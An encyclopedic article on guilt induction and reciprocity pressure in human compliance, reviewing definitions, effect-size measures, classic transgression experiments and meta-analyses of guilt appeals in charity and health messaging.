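# Guilt induction and reciprocity pressure in human compliance

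## What guilt, obligation and compliance mean, and how their effects are measured

Guilt induction is making someone feel guilty to get something from them. Reciprocity pressure is the obligation people feel to give something back to those who have given to them. Either can lead a person to agree to a request they would otherwise refuse. Social psychologists have studied both since the 1960s, mostly in experiments that count how many people agree.

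The same remark often prompts both guilt and obligation. Suppose a woman asks her brother to help her move house on Saturday, and he says he has plans. "After all I've done for you," she replies, and he cancels them. He may feel guilty that she would be carrying boxes alone because of him, which would bother him even if she had never done him a favour. He may also feel obligated because she drove him to hospital appointments all last winter, and he would feel that he owed her something even if she could easily afford movers. Vangelisti and colleagues (1991) sorted the ways people make each other feel guilty in conversation into twelve types. Two of the most common were listing one's sacrifices for the other person and reminding them of what they owe to the relationship. People did both mainly to persuade.

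### Compliance

The brother has complied. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request can be implicit, as in a political advertisement that doesn't literally ask for a vote, so long as the target recognises the pressure to respond in a certain way. The definition doesn't require a change of mind, and the brother may still think that his sister should have hired movers. If she had convinced him that movers break things, and he had come to see his help as the sensible choice, she would have persuaded him in the strict sense of changing a belief. Writers on guilt often use "persuasion" for both, so readers need to check whether the researchers in each study recorded an opinion or an action.

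Obedience is a response to authority. Textbooks such as Macmillan's *Compliance* contrast telling people what to do, which works well for someone with authority over them, with asking, which everyone else has to do. A doctor's expertise is also a kind of authority, so Cialdini and Goldstein separate authority based on expertise from authority based on rank, and obedience is a response to rank. Guilt is mostly used when asking. Ent and Baumeister (2016) suggest in *The Functions of Guilt* that it is a tool especially for people who lack formal power over those they want to influence.

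### Guilt and the emotions near it

Guilt is distress at having harmed or failed someone, or at being about to. It overlaps with related concepts, and each overlap includes cases that are hard to classify.

Most researchers, including Ent and Baumeister, define shame as distress about what one is and guilt as distress about what one did. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, disagree, because people can feel guilty about a trait such as selfishness, and can be ashamed of one particular defect without condemning their whole self. On their account, guilt means seeing oneself as harmful and responsible, while shame means seeing oneself as inadequate. For example, a soldier who tries to flee a battle feels guilty if she dwells on the wrong she has done, and ashamed of the same act if she dwells on her lack of bravery. They also point out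 that a questionnaire common in this research assumes the distinction between self and behaviour in its items, which makes it weaker evidence for that distinction. The objection seems fair. For compliance, though, the two accounts mostly agree, because both tie guilt to something the person could have done differently and may now try to repair.

Regret is broader than guilt because it also covers harm to oneself. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor, where either they or their mother tripped over them at night and broke a foot. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt averaged 7.76 when their mother was hurt and 5.32 when they were. Regret averaged 7.16 and 6.28, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, people still reported a fair amount of guilt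 when they imagined hurting only themselves, much as dieters do after a lapse.

Embarrassment, unlike guilt, needs a real or imagined audience. It also passes sooner and, according to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, involves less sense of responsibility. A man who gave to a charity in the morning and meets its collector again that afternoon, in front of colleagues, may well give a second time to escape the embarrassment, even though he knows he has done nothing wrong. An experimenter counting donations could easily mistake this for guilt. One way to separate the two is to vary whether anyone will see the response. Whatley and colleagues, whose 1999 work Cialdini and Goldstein describe, proposed that people comply in public to relieve shame and fear, and in private to relieve guilt and pity.

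Survivor guilt is the hardest case for the definition, because there may be no misdeed. Murray, Pethania and Medin (2021), in *Survivor Guilt*, cite rates of 55% among survivors of lung cancer and 31% among survivors of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster ten years afterwards. Some survivors believe that something they did or failed to do led to a death. Others feel guilty even though they know they were not to blame. Ent and Baumeister explain such cases by arguing that guilt serves to protect relationships. In their view, good fortune that others did not share can breed resentment, so it threatens a relationship even when nobody is at fault. Miceli and Castelfranchi suspect that these survivors do hold themselves responsible for something, if only for being glad to be alive while others grieve. That fits poorly with the clinical account by Murray and colleagues, in which survivors often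 know that they could have done nothing. On either explanation, people can feel guilty without having done wrong, and many guilt appeals rely on this, such as famine posters aimed at people who did not cause the famine.

### Owing and being thankful

Indebtedness is the uncomfortable sense of owing someone a return. It gets its strength from the norm of reciprocity, the rule that people should return what they have received. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* notes that German uses one word, *Schuld*, for both guilt and debt. The two feelings are hard to separate in practice. Someone who borrows money that a friend can barely spare has wronged nobody, but may feel both obliged to repay it and bad about the cost to the friend.

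Gao, Jolly and colleagues (2024) argue in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness* that indebtedness combines guilt and obligation. They asked 1,619 people in China where their own feelings of indebtedness came from. Some 92% named guilt at having burdened the helper, and 39% named obligation arising from a suspicion that the helper had ulterior motives. They then ran a game in which participants were due to receive electric shocks and anonymous partners appeared to spend their own money to shorten the shocks, though a computer program had fixed the amounts. Participants learned that some partners knew repayment was possible and that others believed it was not. When a partner knew repayment was possible, participants thought that partner expected more back and cared about them less. Participants tended to feel guilt and gratitude when help seemed caring,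 and obligation when it seemed calculated.

The guilt in this model is about having burdened the helper, which differs from guilt about refusing the helper's next request. The brother could feel both. He might be sorry that his sister gave up her winter mornings for him and that he is about to leave her alone with the boxes.

Like indebtedness, gratitude follows a favour and prompts people to give something back, but it is pleasant. *Gratitude Intervention Evokes Indebtedness* reports that lay people often use the words "gratitude" and "indebtedness" interchangeably. The feelings can also occur together. In the three studies of *The proximal experience of gratitude*, people who recalled something they were grateful for also felt more indebted than people in comparison groups. However, *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* (2025) describes earlier work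 by Watkins and colleagues in which a helper's stronger expectation of a return lowered gratitude, raised indebtedness and left people less willing to return the favour. In the events that Gao and colleagues' respondents recalled, gratitude was associated with accepting an offer of help, whereas guilt and obligation were associated with turning it down.

### Guilt after an act, guilt from a message, guilt in advance

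Researchers induce guilt in different ways, and results from one method may not hold for another. In some experiments, they lead people to believe they have just caused damage, such as breaking an experimenter's camera, and then test whether they are more helpful afterwards. The guilt in these studies has a definite cause, which may be unrelated to the request for help.

A guilt appeal is a message meant to make people feel guilty so that they will comply. Its maker usually tells them both what they are at fault for and how to remedy it. A message can be a guilt appeal even if it makes no one feel guilty. O'Keefe (2003) argues that researchers should define messages by their features, not by the states they produce, because a definition based on effects excludes messages that fail. A poster meant to induce guilt may instead irritate people, through reactance (the urge to restore a freedom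 that feels threatened) or persuasion knowledge (what people believe about the motives and tactics of those trying to influence them).

Anticipated guilt leads a person to agree to a request because they imagine how guilty they would feel if they refused. They need not have done anything wrong or feel bad for long. The brother's case is mostly of this kind, since he gives in before he has let anyone down. *Mask wearing as a prosocial behavior* lists charitable giving, organ donation and recycling among the behaviours that correlate with anticipated guilt, though a correlation does not establish that guilt caused them. People's predictions of guilt can also be wrong. In an unpublished study that Ent and Baumeister describe, participants overestimated how guilty they would feel if they missed their personal goals. If the same holds for refusing people, a person can agree to a request to avoid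 more guilt than refusing would have caused.

### Reading an effect size

An effect size is a standard measure of how much a treatment changes an outcome. It lets a reader compare a study that used a ten-point guilt scale with one that counted coins in a collecting tin. The commonest version for scores on a scale is *d*:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

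The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. In the broken-foot study, the two guilt averages were 2.44 points apart and the standard deviation was about 2.45, so d is about 1.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who imagined hurting their mother felt guiltier than about 84% of those who imagined hurting themselves. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Another measure, *g*, corrects d for its tendency to be too high in small samples. With 50 people, the correction lowers 1.00 to 0.98, so the two measures are nearly the same in all but tiny studies.

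The other common measure is *r*, a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation between the treatment and the outcome. With two groups of equal size, the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

The 4 comes from the even split, being 1 divided by ½ × ½, and a lopsided split needs a larger number.

Much of the research on compliance has a yes-or-no outcome, and the same arithmetic works if a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. In an invented example, a charity approaches 200 strangers. Of the 100 who hear a plain request, 30 agree, compared with 40 of the 100 who hear the request with a line designed to make them feel guilty. The averages are 0.30 and 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so d is 0.21 and r is about .10.

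An r of .10 is small by Cohen's standards, but for the charity it means a third more people agreeing, a rise from 30% to 40%. The r for a ten-point gain also depends on the starting rate, and a rise from 5% to 15% gives an r of about .17. It therefore helps to look for the raw percentages behind any coefficient.

Small effects are also easy to miss. If the guilt line did nothing, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, in about one such experiment in seven. The charity would need around 350 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 40%. This is the main reason researchers use meta-analysis, which combines the effect sizes of many studies into an average that gives more weight to the more precise ones. The average comes with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Flaws in the studies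 also affect the average, and it will be too high if researchers leave their failures unpublished.

Meta-analysts also look for moderators, the conditions that make an effect larger or smaller. Possible moderators include the size of the favour and the closeness of the two people. Comparing studies gives weaker evidence than an experiment, because studies that differ in one respect generally differ in others too. A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. *When guilt works* (Peng et al., 2023) treats felt guilt as the mediator of guilt appeals, meaning that the message raises guilt and the wish to be rid of the guilt changes what people think or do. To support such a claim, a study has to show that the message raised guilt. It also has to show that the guilt, rather than pity or embarrassment that rose alongside it, accounts for the compliance, which is much harder.

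Peng and colleagues also treat the type of outcome as a moderator. For compliance, it matters a great deal whether the outcome is verbal (agreeing to a request) or behavioural (carrying it out). Suppose the charity's strangers were agreeing to give blood the following week, and that 18 of the 30 who agreed to the plain request turn up, against 20 of the 40 who agreed after hearing the guilt line. The r for agreeing is still .10, but for turning up it is about .03, and the charity has two extra donors instead of the ten it expected. Guilt and obligation might be especially prone to producing promises that people don't keep, because agreeing relieves much of the discomfort immediately, while the effort of keeping the promise comes later, when the person who asked is no longer there.

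## How feeling guilty makes people comply

In the 1960s social psychologists began to induce guilt by staging accidents and small misdeeds. Students touched a machine rigged to blow up, or gave a fellow student what seemed to be electric shocks. Soon afterwards somebody asked them for a favour, and the researchers compared their answers with those of students who had done no harm.

Freedman, Wallington and Bless (1967) ran three of the best-known experiments. In one, they induced students to lie to the experimenter by denying they knew anything about a test. In the other two, students spilled a set of file cards and made them unusable. Students in all three were then asked to volunteer for further experiments. Carlsmith and Gross (1969) had participants play a teacher who gives a learner a shock for each mistake. The participants were then asked to make phone calls for a campaign to save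 the redwoods. Regan, Williams and Sparling (1972) used the method in a shopping centre, where a man asked women to take his photograph and led some of them to believe they had broken his camera. Each woman then came across a stranger who had spilled some shopping.

*Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior* (Dempsey and Mann, 2017) summarises studies of this kind as showing that people who thought they had done harm were more likely to help. The women in the shopping centre were helping rather than complying in the strict sense, since the stranger did not ask them for anything.

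Guilt could make a large difference to compliance. McMillen and Austin used a similar lie with 80 male students in *Effect of positive feedback on compliance following transgression* (1971). An accomplice, posing as an earlier participant looking for a lost book, told half of them that most of the correct answers on the coming test were "B". The experimenter then asked whether they had heard anything about the experiment, and all of them said no. The students with the tip used it, choosing "B" 15 times on average against 11 for the others. Afterwards the experimenter said they could leave, but that there were about 500 answer sheets to score if they had time. In the simplest comparison, with ten students in each group, those who had lied offered an average of 63 minutes and those who had not offered 1.5.

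### Three explanations

People who had lied offered to score answer sheets, even though scoring them does not undo a lie. One explanation is that guilty people want to repair the harm, either by undoing the damage or by mending their relationship with the victim. Ent and Baumeister's view that guilt protects relationships fits this explanation.

A second explanation is that when people who think of themselves as honest or competent do something dishonest or clumsy, a good deed restores their self-image. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggested that a guilty person can treat an unpleasant favour as "his good deed for the day".

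Cialdini, Darby and Vincent (1973) proposed the third explanation, the negative state relief model. They treated guilt as one of several bad moods and argued that people in a bad mood help because helping cheers them up.

All three explain why a guilty person might help, but they differ about when.

| Explanation | The favour helps a stranger | The victim will never know | Something lifts the person's mood first |
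|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | No extra help | Extra help if the aim is to undo the damage, none if it is to mend the relationship | Extra help, because the harm remains |
| Self-image | Extra help, if the favour is admirable | Extra help, because the helper knows | Less extra help, if the lift also raises self-esteem |
| Mood relief | Extra help, if helping is pleasant | Extra help | Little or no extra help |

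### Victims and strangers

The shopping-centre experiment seems to count against the repair explanation, because picking up a stranger's shopping does not help the man with the broken camera. An experiment by Darlington and Macker (1966) also seems to count against it, because participants who had failed to win points for a needy partner became more willing to donate blood.

In a review of this literature, *Ameliorative helping and the transgression-compliance phenomenon*, Chilenski (1978) argued that few of the experiments cleanly tested compliance with strangers. In over half of them, the request came from the experimenter or someone connected with the experimenter, and people may comply with an experimenter for reasons other than guilt. When Rivera and colleagues (1976) repeated Freedman's lying experiment, lying made no significant difference to compliance. Whether or not they had lied,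 students volunteered more often when the request came from the experimenter they had been dealing with than when it came from a substitute who had just walked in.

Noel (1973) tested whether guilt makes people comply when the person asking has no link to the victim or the experimenter. Participants gave another student false and insulting feedback about an interview, and checks confirmed that they felt bad and believed they had done harm. An unconnected person then asked them to make calls for an anti-pollution campaign, and they were no more willing to do so than other people. Noel repeated the experiment with a request to record readings for a blind student and again found no effect.

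Chilenski's own experiment compared victims with strangers. Forty-four students watched a woman try to solve anagrams and took dimes from her pay when she failed, about four on average. Afterwards, either she or a woman they had never met asked for help with a tedious task that would win back lost money. The students gave their victim more help with the same task, averaging 3.2 on a four-point scale against 1.8 for the stranger. This fits the idea that guilty people try to repair the harm they caused. However, the students had also spent more time with the victim, and Chilenski acknowledged that people might do more for someone they have already dealt with. Comparing them with a group that took no money from the woman would have helped to settle this, but the experiment had no such group.

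Carlsmith and Gross's results are harder to explain as repair. Chilenski discounted them, arguing that their participants were helping the people they had shocked. McMillen and Austin, by contrast, report that compliance was greater when a witness made the request than when the victim did, the opposite of what we would expect if guilty people were trying to repair the harm. They suggest that people who have done harm avoid their victims if they have another way to restore their self-esteem. If so, victims may get less help when they ask in person than when the guilty person can compensate them from a distance.

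More recent experiments support a narrow version of the repair account. In *Guilty feelings, targeted actions*, Cryder, Springer and Morewedge (2012) ran five experiments in which participants could share resources with others. Guilt made them more generous only towards people they had wronged, and only when those people could notice the gift. The self-image and mood accounts predict that guilty people would also give in secret, because they would know about the gift and presumably feel better for it. People who wanted only to undo the damage should have given in secret too. The fact that they didn't suggests that they wanted to put things right with the other person.

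Guilt can leave bystanders worse off. Mind and Culture's *Guilt hurts* describes experiments by de Hooge and colleagues in which some participants learned that their poor performance had cost another person money. They then divided money or lottery tickets among themselves and a small group. The guilty participants gave more to the victim but less to others in the group. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* reports a replication in which transgressors again favoured the victim by giving a third person less, while protecting their own share.

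Much of the older evidence is consistent with targeted repair. Some of the supposed third parties were experimenters or their associates, so a student who had lied to an experimenter could make amends by volunteering for more experiments. In other studies the victim made the request, or the favour would undo the damage. The shopping-centre experiment is the main exception. The women owed the second stranger nothing, and the man with the camera had no part in the favour. But Regan and colleagues did not report a measure of guilt, so the women may instead have helped out of embarrassment or to prove to themselves that they were not careless people. It is also only one field experiment, and Noel's two null results are evidence against the effect.

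If guilty people try to make amends specifically to the person they wronged, then whoever seems to have been wronged is best placed to benefit from that guilt. For this reason, guilt is one proposed explanation of the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person whose large request was just refused then makes a smaller one.

### Private amends

Help that the victim will never know about is difficult to study, because people behave better in public even when they have done nothing wrong. In *Interpersonal Determinants Of Helping And The Transgression-compliance Relationship*, 63 people saw someone else spill a box of computer cards and were then asked to volunteer for an unrelated experiment. They were more willing to help in public than anonymously.

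Heilman, Hodgson and Hornstein (1972) reduced the pressure of being seen by leaving participants alone when a table leaf collapsed and spilled another researcher's photographic slides. Participants believed they could leave without being identified. Notes nearby told them how important the slides were and whether a prompt report would allow the owner to undo the damage. People reported the accident more often when the harm was great, and when it was great, they reported it more often if it was reversible. Those who reported it did not also volunteer for an unrelated project of the owner's. This is good evidence that they cared about undoing the harm, though reporting the accident also let the owner know who was sorry.

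Anticipated guilt may depend less on an audience. In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues ran dictator games with 7,978 people. In these games, one person decides how to split money with another, who has no say. The researchers varied whether participants had information about the consequences of their decisions and whether others could observe them. According to Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, people were more generous when they knew the negative consequences of their choices, and the effect appeared to come from guilt rather than concern about others' judgement. The recipients were strangers, but this doesn't contradict Cryder and colleagues, whose participants had already wronged someone and were deciding whether to make amends. A person dividing money is still deciding whether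 to wrong the recipient.

### Praise, good news and bad moods

McMillen and Austin also tested the effect of making the liars feel better before the request. Some students received a bogus personality report that praised their self-assurance and their poise in unfamiliar situations. Among liars who had heard nothing about their test results, this praise cut the average offer from 63 minutes to 29.5. The experimenter also told some students that they had done well on the test and that it would count towards their course. Liars who got this news without the praise offered 18 minutes, and those who got both offered 11.

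The other two accounts can explain such a drop, but the repair account cannot, because the experimenter was just as deceived as before. McMillen and Austin interpret the results in terms of self-esteem, which seems reasonable for the personality report. It fits the test score less well, because profiting from a lie seems unlikely to restore people's belief in their own honesty. A better mood is a more plausible explanation for that result. Honest students who heard the same good news became more helpful, offering 40.5 minutes instead of 1.5, possibly because they felt they owed the experimenter something. With ten students in each group, the exact figures are unreliable, but the reversal is too large to attribute to chance.

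The kind of favour also matters. In *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* (1974), people who had transgressed complied most with a socially desirable request. When asked to circulate a petition on an issue that was not socially desirable, they were no more compliant than anyone else. The self-image account predicts this, because helping such a cause does little for a person's self-respect. The result is also compatible with mood relief, because collecting signatures for such a cause is unlikely to improve anyone's mood.

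The mood-relief explanation fits the evidence on other bad moods less well. If guilt increases helping only because it is unpleasant, sadness should increase it too. Carlson and Miller (1987) pooled earlier studies and found support for a link between guilt and helping, but none for a link with sadness or negative feeling in general. Cialdini and Fultz (1990) disputed their methods, but Dempsey and Mann, who review the exchange, find Carlson and Miller's reply more convincing.

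A bad mood can also make people less likely to comply. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes a study by Forgas (1998) in which library users opened an envelope containing either humorous cartoons or pictures of car accidents. Someone then asked them for paper. Those who had seen the accidents were in a worse mood and were less likely to hand it over, especially when the request was rude. Bad moods sometimes increase helping, and Dolinski cites depressed people who helped eagerly when the task sounded pleasant. But people in intense distress tend to be preoccupied with their own problems. The wish to relieve a bad mood probably explains part of why guilty people help, particularly when the favour is agreeable, but it doesn't explain why guilt should increase helping more than sadness does.

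### Whether the participants felt guilty

All of this assumes that the participants felt guilty, and few of the early researchers checked. Brock and Buss (1964) measured guilt after participants had given what they believed were shocks, and the average was below the midpoint of the scale. Chilenski's explanation is that people don't feel very guilty about harm an experimenter told them to cause. That would not apply to lying, but in Wallington (1973), lying about a test did not affect participants' sadness, self-evaluation or any of the several other feelings measured. Chilenski's students also rated themselves as not guilty on the whole, yet they helped their victims.

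Dempsey and Mann tried to update the classic design with 202 students. For some students, the computer appeared to crash fatally while they were using it. Later, a research assistant mentioned that a professor would appreciate help with a five-minute survey in another room, and the researchers checked who had completed it. Of the students who were alone when their computer crashed, 48% did the survey, against 32% of those whose computer worked normally. The difference was not statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eight. The crash also did not make students feel guilty. On a scale from 1 to 5, guilt averaged 1.74 after a crash and 1.59 without one. The assistant had told students that the computers were old, which may have given them an excuse. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what guilt does, but it suggests that a staged accident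 may not produce guilt.

Guilt predicts generosity in some studies that measured it. *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* describes a cooperative game in which participants learned that they were responsible for the pair's failure. The guiltier they felt, the larger the share of the reward they gave their partner, however close the friendship. This is a correlation among people who all received the same bad news, so more conscientious people may have both felt guiltier and given more. Because the study measured guilt, it is still more direct evidence than experiments in which a machine breaks and the participant is then asked for a favour.

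Some of the evidence also concerns promises to help rather than actual help. Ten of the 16 experiments that Chilenski classified by type of measure did not record actual helping, and most of those recorded only whether people said they would help. McMillen and Austin's students never scored any answer sheets, because the experiment ended once they had named a time. Rivera and colleagues checked whether their volunteers turned up, and found that neither the lie nor the identity of the experimenter affected attendance.

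### The average effect and its correction

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 effect sizes and found an average population correlation (ρ) of .26 between induced guilt and compliance. For the charity in the earlier example, a correlation of .26 would raise agreement from 30% to about 56%. This figure is for guilt that people experience, and messages designed to make people feel guilty have a weaker effect.

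Boster and colleagues then corrected the average for two flaws in the studies, which raised it to .35. One was measurement error in the independent variable, here guilt. Assigning someone to the guilty group is an imperfect way of making them guilty. Some people shrug off a broken camera, and some in the control group feel guilty about something else. This makes the groups more alike than they should be and shrinks the correlation. The standard correction is

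corrected r = observed r / √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences, from 0 to 1.

The other flaw was restriction of range in compliance. If nearly everyone in a study refuses, there is little variation in compliance for guilt to explain. A common correction for this is

corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where u is the spread of compliance without the restriction, divided by the spread in the study. To take invented values, a reliability of .75 would raise .26 to .30, and a u of 1.19 would then raise .30 to .35. So fairly modest flaws are enough to account for the difference.

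These formulas assume that measurement errors are random. They also require a good estimate of reliability, which is hard to get for experiments in which nobody measured guilt, and knowledge of how widely compliance would vary without the restriction. The corrected figure estimates how strongly guilt and compliance would be related under ideal measurement. Someone making a real request induces guilt imperfectly and can expect a correlation closer to .26. Neither correction accounts for unpublished studies that failed to find an effect.

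Boster and colleagues coded the studies for many possible moderators and found no evidence that any of them mattered. After the two corrections, no variation between studies remained to explain. Taken at face value, this means guilt increases compliance by about the same amount in all situations, which is hard to reconcile with Cryder and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on who receives the help. The experiments are better evidence on that question because they varied the recipient directly, while dividing 47 effects into groups leaves few in each group to compare.

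The two findings may also concern different behaviour. Cryder's participants were sharing resources, while Boster and colleagues analysed compliance with requests. A person who already feels guilty may be especially reluctant to fail someone by refusing a request, even if the person asking is a stranger.

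## Messages designed to make people feel guilty

Charities and campaigners have to produce guilt with a message rather than wait for people to do something wrong. *When guilt works* divides such a message into an induction, which shows people that they have fallen short of a standard they accept, and a remedy, which gives them something to do about it.

In 2016 the drug company Merck ran a television advert of this kind for its vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes how the advert showed a woman with cervical cancer, flashed back to her childhood, and asked whether her mother and father had known about the vaccine. The question induces guilt by holding the parents responsible for one decision they could control, without criticising their worth as parents, and the victim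 is their own daughter. Most parents watching did not have a daughter with cancer, so the advert relied on anticipated guilt, which they could avoid by having their daughters vaccinated. Monique Turner, who studies guilt appeals at Michigan State University, admired the design, but the campaign drew strong protest.

Famine appeals usually rely on what psychologists call existential guilt, which well-off people can feel at the sight of a starving child, rather than on blame. The remedy is a donation, which is much easier than, say, quitting smoking for one's children. Environmental appeals can be written with or without blame. In an experiment by Chang (2012), the message blamed readers' use of traditional printers for pollution and offered an environmentally friendly printer as the remedy.

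### The average effect

Peng and colleagues combined 26 experiments (7,512 participants) that compared a guilt appeal with a neutral control. This requirement ruled out 1,014 of the 1,168 articles they screened, because most researchers had compared guilt with another emotion or with a different amount of guilt. The 26 experiments produced 127 effect sizes, since most measured several outcomes. The average effect was g = 0.19 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). For the charity in the earlier example, an effect of this size would raise agreement from 30% to about 39%. The average excludes two extreme results from a single article, 1.87 and 2.21, which would have raised it to 0.24.

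In ten of the 26 experiments, participants recalled or imagined something that made them feel guilty, which is quite different from reading a charity's leaflet. Those experiments averaged 0.35. The 15 that used persuasive messages averaged 0.19, so the overall figure is still a fair estimate for messages.

The results varied far more than chance would explain. Peng and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.24, or a standard deviation of about 0.49, which is more than twice the average effect of 0.19. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third are below zero. Some of this variation comes from mixing different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that a third of guilt appeals reduce donations, but the average is still a poor guide to what any particular message will do.

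The effect was largest on guilt itself, at 0.46. It was 0.29 for intentions, 0.16 for behaviour and 0.14 for attitudes, and close to zero for beliefs and for emotions other than guilt. Two results for motivation averaged 0.33. The overall average of 0.19 includes 18 measurements of guilt, which show that the messages made people feel guilty but not that they persuaded anyone. Without those 18, and counting each remaining effect equally, the average falls to about 0.15.

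The gap between intentions and behaviour may mean that guilt produces promises people don't keep, but it could also arise because different studies measured different outcomes. When Peng and colleagues adjusted for several other features of the messages, the effect on behaviour was slightly larger than the effect on intentions, though the difference was well within the margin of error. A fair test would ask the same people what they intended and then check what they did.

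### Blame, remedies and timing

Peng and colleagues also compared experiments by the content of the message and how researchers tested it. The table gives the main averages, with the number of studies for each in brackets.

| What differed | Average effect (g) | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Message blamed the reader: 0.08 (12) | Message only described the harm: 0.36 (14) |
| Remedy | Offered: 0.22 (23) | Not offered: −0.20 (3) |
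| Cause of the harm | Presented as changeable: 0.23 (16) | Not presented as changeable: 0.09 (10) |
| Victim | In a personal relationship with the reader: 0.20 (8) | Stranger: 0.15 (9) |
| Time of measurement | Immediately: 0.21 (23) | After more than a week: −0.03 (1) |
| Purpose | Education: 0.34 (7) | Advertising or marketing: −0.11 (2) |

The result for blame is the most surprising, since most definitions of guilt include a sense of responsibility. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may feel obliged to relieve suffering they did not cause, which is the premise of famine appeals. They also suggest that people often reject blame from others. Someone may admit to using a printer, for example, but deny that it did any real harm. Robin Nabi, a persuasion researcher interviewed by Scientific American, recommends saying that "we" need to act instead of "you". On this evidence, Merck took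 a risk by blaming parents.

Wording can also blame people's character rather than their behaviour. In an experiment by Turner, people read one of two adverts promoting tests for sexually transmitted diseases. Both asked who or what would give a partner a disease. One listed forgetful and uninformed behaviour among the answers, and the other listed selfish and irresponsible people. Readers of the second advert were more likely to feel angry and manipulated. This supports the finding that appeals work better when they present the cause as changeable, although angry readers may still take a test.

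Offering a remedy seems to matter a great deal, with a gap of 0.42 between messages with and without one. But only three studies tested messages without one. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which about 400 people saw posters about texting while driving. All the posters warned of the danger, and some also recommended silencing the phone and said this could save lives. People who saw the recommendation were less defensive and reported stronger intentions not to text. Those posters added both hope and practical advice, so either could have made the difference.

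Messages can also push people too hard to make amends. Graton and Ric (2017), whose experiments Peng and colleagues describe, found that guilty people paid more attention to subtle cues about making amends and viewed them more favourably. An explicit demand, such as a request for a donation, may make them feel coerced, which is a problem for charities because they rely on such requests.

Timing matters for any request that people must act on later. The average effect fell from 0.21 immediately after the message to 0.13 within a week, and disappeared after that. Guilt wearing off would explain the decline, but the within-a-week figure comes from two studies and the later one from a single study that contributed two effects. This is too little evidence to conclude that a guilt appeal is useless after a week.

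The victim's relationship to the reader made little difference. Messages about someone close to the reader averaged 0.20, against 0.15 for strangers and 0.27 for a category that was mostly animals and the environment. These experiments are a weak test of many theorists' expectation that guilt is stronger in close relationships, because describing a victim as a friend may not make readers feel as they would about a real friend.

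### Whether these differences are real

Messages that blame people may also differ from the others in other ways, so Peng and colleagues put six features of the experiments into a single regression to estimate how much each matters when the others are held constant. Most of the differences became too uncertain to rely on. The estimated advantage of offering a remedy was 0.56, with a confidence interval from −0.44 to 1.56. The estimated difference for messages that blame people was −0.28, the same as in the simple comparison, but its interval, from −0.60 to 0.04, just included zero.

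The researchers also report that messages describing a controllable cause had significantly smaller effects, but their confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.54 to 2.24, which includes zero. The only result that remained clear in the regression was that guilt appeals change guilt more than they change other outcomes.

The simple comparisons also have a problem. Peng and colleagues report that every feature they examined this way made a significant difference, including where the participants came from. But the averages were 0.19 for online panels, 0.19 for university students and 0.20 for community samples, and no sensible test would find a significant difference between those numbers. They probably tested whether the averages differed from zero, which would be true even if the feature made no difference. The sizes of the gaps are still worth knowing, but the significance tests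 add almost nothing to them.

The result for blame deserves the most confidence of those in the table. It compares 12 studies with 14 others, and the estimate barely changed in the regression, but the comparison is still between different experiments. The comparison of education with advertising is weaker. In a separate regression on study methods, education still had a large advantage of 0.65, but the interval ran from almost exactly zero to 1.31, and only two of the studies were about advertising.

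### Missing failures

Published studies had an average effect size of 0.22, while four unpublished ones, a category that includes students' theses, averaged 0.01. One would expect this gap if journals mostly accept experiments that find an effect, but Peng and colleagues conclude that there is no publication bias.

Peng and colleagues relied mainly on tests that look for an imbalance among small studies. Results from small studies vary widely, so if the failures go unpublished, the published ones will tend to show large effects. They found no such tendency. They also used trim and fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the range of results. They found none missing from the right, where unusually successful studies would be, but unpublished failures would leave a gap on the left. Finally, they calculated that it would take 6,035 missing null results to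 make the average effect statistically non-significant. That makes it unlikely that the true average is zero, but it doesn't rule out a true average of, say, half the published one.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers asked colleagues for unpublished studies and received none, and they discarded 20 articles that did not report usable statistics, more than the 18 they kept. But four unpublished studies are too few to establish that the true effect is close to zero. The gap also shrank from 0.21 to 0.15, with a wide margin of error, when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. It seems safest to treat 0.19 as an upper estimate. Wei Peng said in Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* that guilt "will not generate some magic outcome".

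### Stronger appeals

Messages that try harder to make people feel guilty may be less persuasive. *Guilt and Social Influence* (O'Keefe, 2000), an early review, combined five studies that compared more explicit guilt appeals with less explicit ones and found a correlation of −.26 between explicitness and persuasion. Yet the same review found that people who had done something wrong complied more, with an average r of .28, close to the .26 that Boster and colleagues later reported.

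O'Keefe's two figures are nearly equal in size but opposite in direction, and for years they shaped how researchers approached the question. Guilt that people already feel seems to help someone making a request, while an obvious attempt to create it may backfire. Some researchers proposed that moderate appeals work best, because mild ones produce too little guilt and strong ones provoke resistance. Others expected persuasion to rise steadily with guilt.

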